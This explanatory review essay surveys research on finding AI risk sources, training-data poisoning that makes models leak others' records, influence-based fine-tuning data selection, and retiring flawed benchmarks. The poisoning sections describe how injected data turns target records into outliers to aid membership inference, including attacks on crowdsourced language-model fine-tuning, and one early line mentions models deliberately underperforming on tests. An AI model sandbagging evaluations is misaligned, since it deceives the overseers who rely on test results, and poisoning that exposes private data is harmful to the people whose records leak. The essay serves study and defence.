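Lists have limits even for identifying risks. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers start with known risks, using resources such as the AI Risk Repository, and exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. They do not mention the catalog here, but they name only two resources as examples. Developers should then have red teams search for dangers that nobody has listed. For example, a model that can read very long documents may have learned little about biological weapons in training, but a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

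### Open problems in finding risk sources

Ziosi and colleagues examine this step in more detail in their 2026 paper, in which they thank San Joaquin. They find that many leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as help with weapons, and propensities, such as deliberately underperforming on tests. The frameworks pay less systematic attention to how people will deploy a model and what it will have access to. A model that can only answer questions may become much more dangerous once someone connects it to a bank account, even though its score on a capability test stays the same.

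Older industries have structured ways to look for such problems. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each part of a process and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For the medicines app, they would use "more" to ask what happens if it recommends too high a dose, and "no" to ask what happens if it leaves out a warning. In a fishbone analysis, they start with the poisoned patient and work backwards to possible causes.

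Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer easily to general-purpose models. Engineers developed them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. A chemical plant has a limited number of valves, but the users of a language model can ask it almost anything. Fishbone analysis also works poorly for risks whose causes reinforce one another, such as companies cutting safety work because their competitors do.

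Lists of risks can help, but Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warn that such lists take a long time to develop and can make readers think they are complete. Many databases of past incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

The paper also raises a problem for the catalog's other half, the measures. Risk management standards require companies to consider how well a control works in practice and how it might fail. Engineers in older industries can draw on years of experience for this, but many AI controls are recent, and some have no sustained record of real-world use. The catalog labels some of these measures "experimental", but a measure without the label may still lack the evidence an engineer would need to fill in a key control indicator.

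The authors list two open problems for this step. One is how to account for deployment and human behaviour, and the other is how to find risks that arise from complex interactions or that nobody yet knows about. The catalog helps somewhat with the first, since its entries on societal harms and agents cover several ways a model's setting can make it dangerous. But its part on deployment consists almost entirely of measures, so a company using that part as a checklist would find many more measures to take than risks to look for.

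## Papers on poisoned data, fine-tuning data and outdated benchmarks

The catalog covers poisoned training data, fine-tuning and leaked test questions in a few lines each. San Joaquin has also co-written three papers that discuss them at greater length. Two report experiments on models that are small by today's standards, and the third proposes a policy on benchmarks.

### Poisoned data that exposes other people's data

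Security researchers had long studied data poisoning as a way to make a model less accurate. They had separately studied how to extract private information from a finished model. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) combined the two by asking whether someone who can add a little data to a training set can make the model reveal more about everyone else's data.

Most of their experiments concern **membership inference**, in which an attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on the patients in a cancer trial, anyone who could show that a person's record was in the data would learn that person's diagnosis. The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on.

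The authors describe the attack as a game. A challenger collects a dataset D and either includes a target record x or leaves it out. The attacker contributes some poisoned data P, the challenger trains a model on everything, and the attacker queries the model and guesses whether x was there. The attacker therefore has to distinguish a model trained on

D ∪ P from one trained on D ∪ P ∪ {x}.

The poison has to increase the difference that the real record makes. Making the model memorise x doesn't help, because the model would then recognise x whether or not the real record was in the training data. Instead, the poison makes x look like an outlier, an example that does not fit the rest of the data, since outliers have an unusually large effect on a model.

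One target was a picture of a ship. Without poisoning, the model's confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% whether or not the picture had been in the training data. With poisoning, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture had been there and no more than 2.4% if it had not, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the picture had been in the training data.

The table shows the main results. Each percentage is the share of true cases the attacker finds while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the other cases.

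| What the attacker wants to know | Share of data poisoned | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a given image was in the training data | About 0.03% per target | 7% | 59% |
| A person's gender, from a model that predicts income | About 0.07% per target | 1% | 30% |
| A six-digit secret in a language model's training text | 0.3% | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses (median) |
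| Which of another party's images were in the training data | 50% | 9% | 16% |

The smallest shares count only the poisoned examples aimed at one target. To save time, the authors attacked 250 images at once, with up to 4,000 poisoned examples in total. The model's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, which an owner might notice. They got similar results with 50 targets, so the attacks do not seem to have depended on one another. The result for the six-digit secret assumes that the attacker can influence the text that comes before the secret.

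Poisoning increased the privacy risk most for records that had been safest. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, the attacker's success rate rose from 0.1% to 43%. Earlier research had suggested that privacy attacks mainly threaten people with unusual data, but here an attacker could make ordinary records vulnerable too by making them unusual.

The last row of the table matters for organisations that pool data. Two hospitals might use a cryptographic protocol to train a shared model without showing each other their records. The protocol guarantees that neither learns anything beyond what the model reveals. A dishonest hospital could follow every step and still choose its own data so that the model reveals more about the other's records.

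A significant limitation of the targeted attacks is that the attacker must know the target record or something very similar. The authors also set no limit on how conspicuous the poisoned data could be, so they did not test whether someone inspecting the data would catch it. They suggest differential privacy as a defence, which limits how much any single record can change the model during training. They tested a simpler, related method that caps how much any one example's error counts. A moderate cap weakened the targeted attack but had no effect on the attack that used half the data. A stricter cap reduced accuracy from 91% to 87%.

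According to a note in the paper, San Joaquin formalised the games with Tramèr and Shokri and worked on the membership inference experiments, including those in which the attacker controls half the data. Other co-authors ran the experiments on personal attributes and secret numbers. The paper lists its authors in reverse alphabetical order, so his position in the list does not indicate his share of the work.

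Later researchers have removed some of the limitations. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied companies that fine-tune a model on conversations contributed by users. Their attacker knows only the general subject of the data and sees only the model's answers. When the attacker added 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 honest ones, the share of other people's questions recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% in another. The best filter they tried still missed most of the poisoned examples. This threat is more realistic than the one in 2022, although more than nine in ten questions did not leak in this form.

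In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that differential privacy stopped a poisoned model from reproducing secrets directly but did not stop all leakage. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks hidden in pretrained models before a company downloads them and fine-tunes them on its own data. Researchers tested these attacks mostly on smaller models, so it is unclear how well they work on large ones.

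### Choosing fine-tuning data by influence

San Joaquin is the first author of the second paper, *In2Core* (San Joaquin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which came out of his work at CNRS. The team wanted to make fine-tuning less demanding for groups without much computing power, so they found the most useful examples in a dataset and trained on those alone.

To measure usefulness, they used an **influence function**, which estimates how a model's error on test examples would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The alternative is to retrain the model once for every example, which nobody could afford with 50,000 of them. For a training example z and a set of evaluation examples V, the estimate is

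I(z, V) = −g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the model's error on z, the direction of a small parameter change that would increase that error fastest. g_V is the average gradient over the evaluation examples. H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves around the current parameters, and is needed to work out how far the parameters would move.

In a model with a single parameter, these are ordinary numbers. If g_V is 2, g_z is 3 and H is 6, the influence is −1. The minus sign means that learning more from z would reduce the error on the evaluation set, and the authors call such an example a proponent. If g_z were −3, the influence would be +1, and z would be an opponent, an example that increases the error.

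The method starts with a reference model that someone has already fine-tuned on the whole dataset. It then has three steps:

1. Calculate the influence of every training example on the evaluation set.
2. Rank the examples by influence.
3. Keep as many of the strongest proponents as the budget allows.

A fresh model is then fine-tuned on the remaining examples. This method requires one full fine-tuning run to avoid another later, so the authors use a smaller reference model for the first run. In their tests, they used the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B to choose data for Mistral-7B, which is almost four times its size. They also saved memory by approximating the Hessian and using only some of each model's layers.

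The full dataset had 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the evaluation set had 250 others. The authors scored models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The best 25,000 examples gave lower perplexity than 25,000 random ones.

It is less clear whether they also beat the full 50,000, because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, the model trained on half the data had lower perplexity than the one trained on all of it. According to the caption of the figure with these results, the chosen half beat every group "except Full in all cases". The two statements are compatible only if the half won some comparisons and lost others. This happened in the appendix with a third model, Llama2-7B, where the chosen half beat the full dataset when Gemma-2B was the reference model but lost when Llama2-7B was its own reference.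 The abstract's claim of "similar performance" is more cautious.

A more serious problem is that the authors used the same 250 dialogues to choose the training data and to score the result. None of the 250 was in the training data, but the method picked examples because they helped with those dialogues, so the model may have scored well on them without improving more generally. A fair test would have needed a second set of dialogues that played no part in the selection.

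The closest thing to an independent check is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. Gemma-2B scored 0.32 after training on all the data and 0.30 after training on the chosen half. The authors see this as similar performance, but guessing gives 0.25, so the score had little room to fall. They did not report an MMLU score for a random half, so it is unclear whether choosing the data well helped or any 25,000 dialogues would have done as well.

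The paper also uses influence functions to judge whether a training set covers a given question. Across the 250 dialogues, the influence of the whole training set correlated with perplexity at 0.56, while the similarity in meaning between the training set and the dialogue had almost no correlation with it (−0.087). Some of that advantage arises because influence is calculated from the same kind of error that perplexity measures. The method could still help a company find the questions for which its model needs more data.

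San Joaquin and colleagues acknowledged that they scored examples one at a time and left the effects of groups to future work. This has proved to be an important gap. If two examples are nearly identical, each can look valuable, but adding the second achieves little. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, measured the effect by choosing 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. They report these average scores over seven tasks:

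| How the examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.00 |
| By individual influence | 57.31 |
| By influence, allowing for overlap between examples | 66.85 |

Selecting examples by their individual influence did worse than selecting them at random. On a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 19.35, against 46.75 for random selection. In2Core probably suffers less from this, because keeping half of a dataset is less likely to remove whole topics than keeping a twentieth. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JI2S*, also accounted for joint effects and found that training on their selection beat training on the full dataset. This supports In2Core's broader idea that less data can be better, but not its way of choosing the data.

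How well a selection method works also depends on how many examples it selects. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues compared methods for selecting 500 to 10,000 examples. Gradient-based methods, which include influence functions, often did best on average when few examples were selected. Their advantage shrank as the number grew, and random subsets often matched or beat popular methods. In2Core's 25,000 examples are well above that range, so the missing MMLU score for a random subset matters more.

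In2Core's use of a small reference model has held up better. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM FineTuning*, Chen et al. built small models to imitate the influence scores of a larger one. One with 1.5 billion parameters selected data better than a ready-made model with 1.7 billion. A small model can therefore select data well, but a ready-made one, as used in In2Core, is not the best option.

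### When to retire a benchmark

MMLU has its own problems and is one of the main examples in *Deprecating Benchmarks*. In the paper, "deprecating" a benchmark means advising people to stop using it to evaluate current and future models. San Joaquin conceived the paper's topic, led the project and wrote most of the policy sections, while Gipiškis developed the criteria.

They argue that companies and benchmark makers rarely retire outdated benchmarks on their own. A company has little reason to drop a test on which its model scores well, and a new test makes old scores harder to compare. A benchmark's makers may want to protect their reputation, or may have run out of money to maintain it. The paper therefore proposes seven criteria for deciding when a benchmark no longer serves its purpose.

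| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models score near the maximum, so the test no longer separates them | GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems |
| Contamination | Models have memorised questions that leaked into their training data | Leaked test sets |
| Statistical bias | The mix of answers rewards a shortcut | A model that calls every case normal scores well if anomalies are rare |
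| High annotation error rate | Too many of the official answers or questions are faulty | MMLU's virology questions |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters or is effectively solved | Unscrambling letters as a test of reasoning |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies real use too much | Finding one fact in a long text, when users need several combined |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Labels that reflect outdated social conventions |

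An earlier study cited in the paper found errors in 6.49% of all MMLU questions and in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. If every faulty question had the wrong official answer, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and any model that scored higher would have reproduced some of the mistakes. The virology score is close to useless, but most of the other questions are sound, so discarding the whole test would waste them.

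For cases like this, the paper distinguishes **partial deprecation** from **full deprecation**. In a partial deprecation, someone corrects or removes the faulty portion and publishes a new version. It suits leaked questions, unbalanced answers and limited errors. Full deprecation is for benchmarks whose whole task is obsolete or rests on a bad assumption, which correcting individual questions would not fix. By this reasoning, MMLU's maintainers would withdraw or rebuild the virology section and correct the remaining errors.

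The process has three phases. In **assessment**, the benchmark's developers or an outside body check it against the criteria and decide how much of it to retire. In **reporting**, they publish their reasons and evidence, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read old scores. In **notification**, they tell users, preferably through the channels where the benchmark first appeared. They also mark it clearly as retired, much as journals mark retracted articles.

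Outside bodies can act when a benchmark's developers don't. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group has made a test of whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals. A government safety institute finds flaws and asks the group to retire the test, but the group has lost its funding and nobody replies. After a set period, the institute adds the test to its own list of retired benchmarks. In another scenario, the institute acts first because the matter is urgent, the group appeals, and the two end up with an improved version of the test.

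San Joaquin and his co-authors want the EU's AI Office to take the institute's role. It would regularly review benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, by reading companies' reports and published criticism, testing models itself or consulting experts. It would then publish a list of retired benchmarks with a report on each, hear appeals, and notify national authorities. Companies with models on the EU market would have to update their documentation by a deadline. The authors infer that the Office has this authority from the AI Act's provisions on evaluations and on benchmarks for classifying models, and argue that the list would serve both purposes.

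They also recommend giving benchmarks version numbers, so that readers can tell which edition a score refers to, and planning for a benchmark's retirement from the day it is created. Both measures take little effort and are hard to object to. Their suggestion that authorities could block access to models tested on retired benchmarks is more doubtful. A company may run an old test alongside several good ones to compare a new model with its predecessors, which harms nobody. It would make more sense to penalise companies that rely on a retired test as their main evidence of safety.

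The framework's largest gap is its lack of thresholds. The authors say thresholds were beyond the paper's scope, and they compare their criteria to case law, which becomes more precise as decisions accumulate. The omission is reasonable for a first proposal, but it leaves the hardest decisions open. Two panels could agree that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty and disagree about whether that is too many, and a company that wants to keep a benchmark on which its models score well could easily argue that it isn't.

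Benchmarks can also become outdated. As an illustration, the authors drafted a retirement report for SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software problems. The retirement, set for six months after the announcement, is fictional, but reviewers had in fact filtered out 68.3% of the tasks they examined, for reasons such as vague instructions and tests that could reject correct solutions.

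Models improve quickly, so a company could launch a new one within those six months and still advertise its score on the faulty test. The draft report directs users to SWE-bench Verified, which contains only tasks that passed the review, but that test will also need replacing once models score near its maximum.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful if it measures something dangerous. If every new model gets almost full marks on a test of how well it can help with chemical weapons, the test no longer ranks the models, but it still gives a regulator a reason to demand safeguards. The Office would need to keep considering such results after retiring the test, and could do so in the advice on interpreting old scores that the paper provides for.
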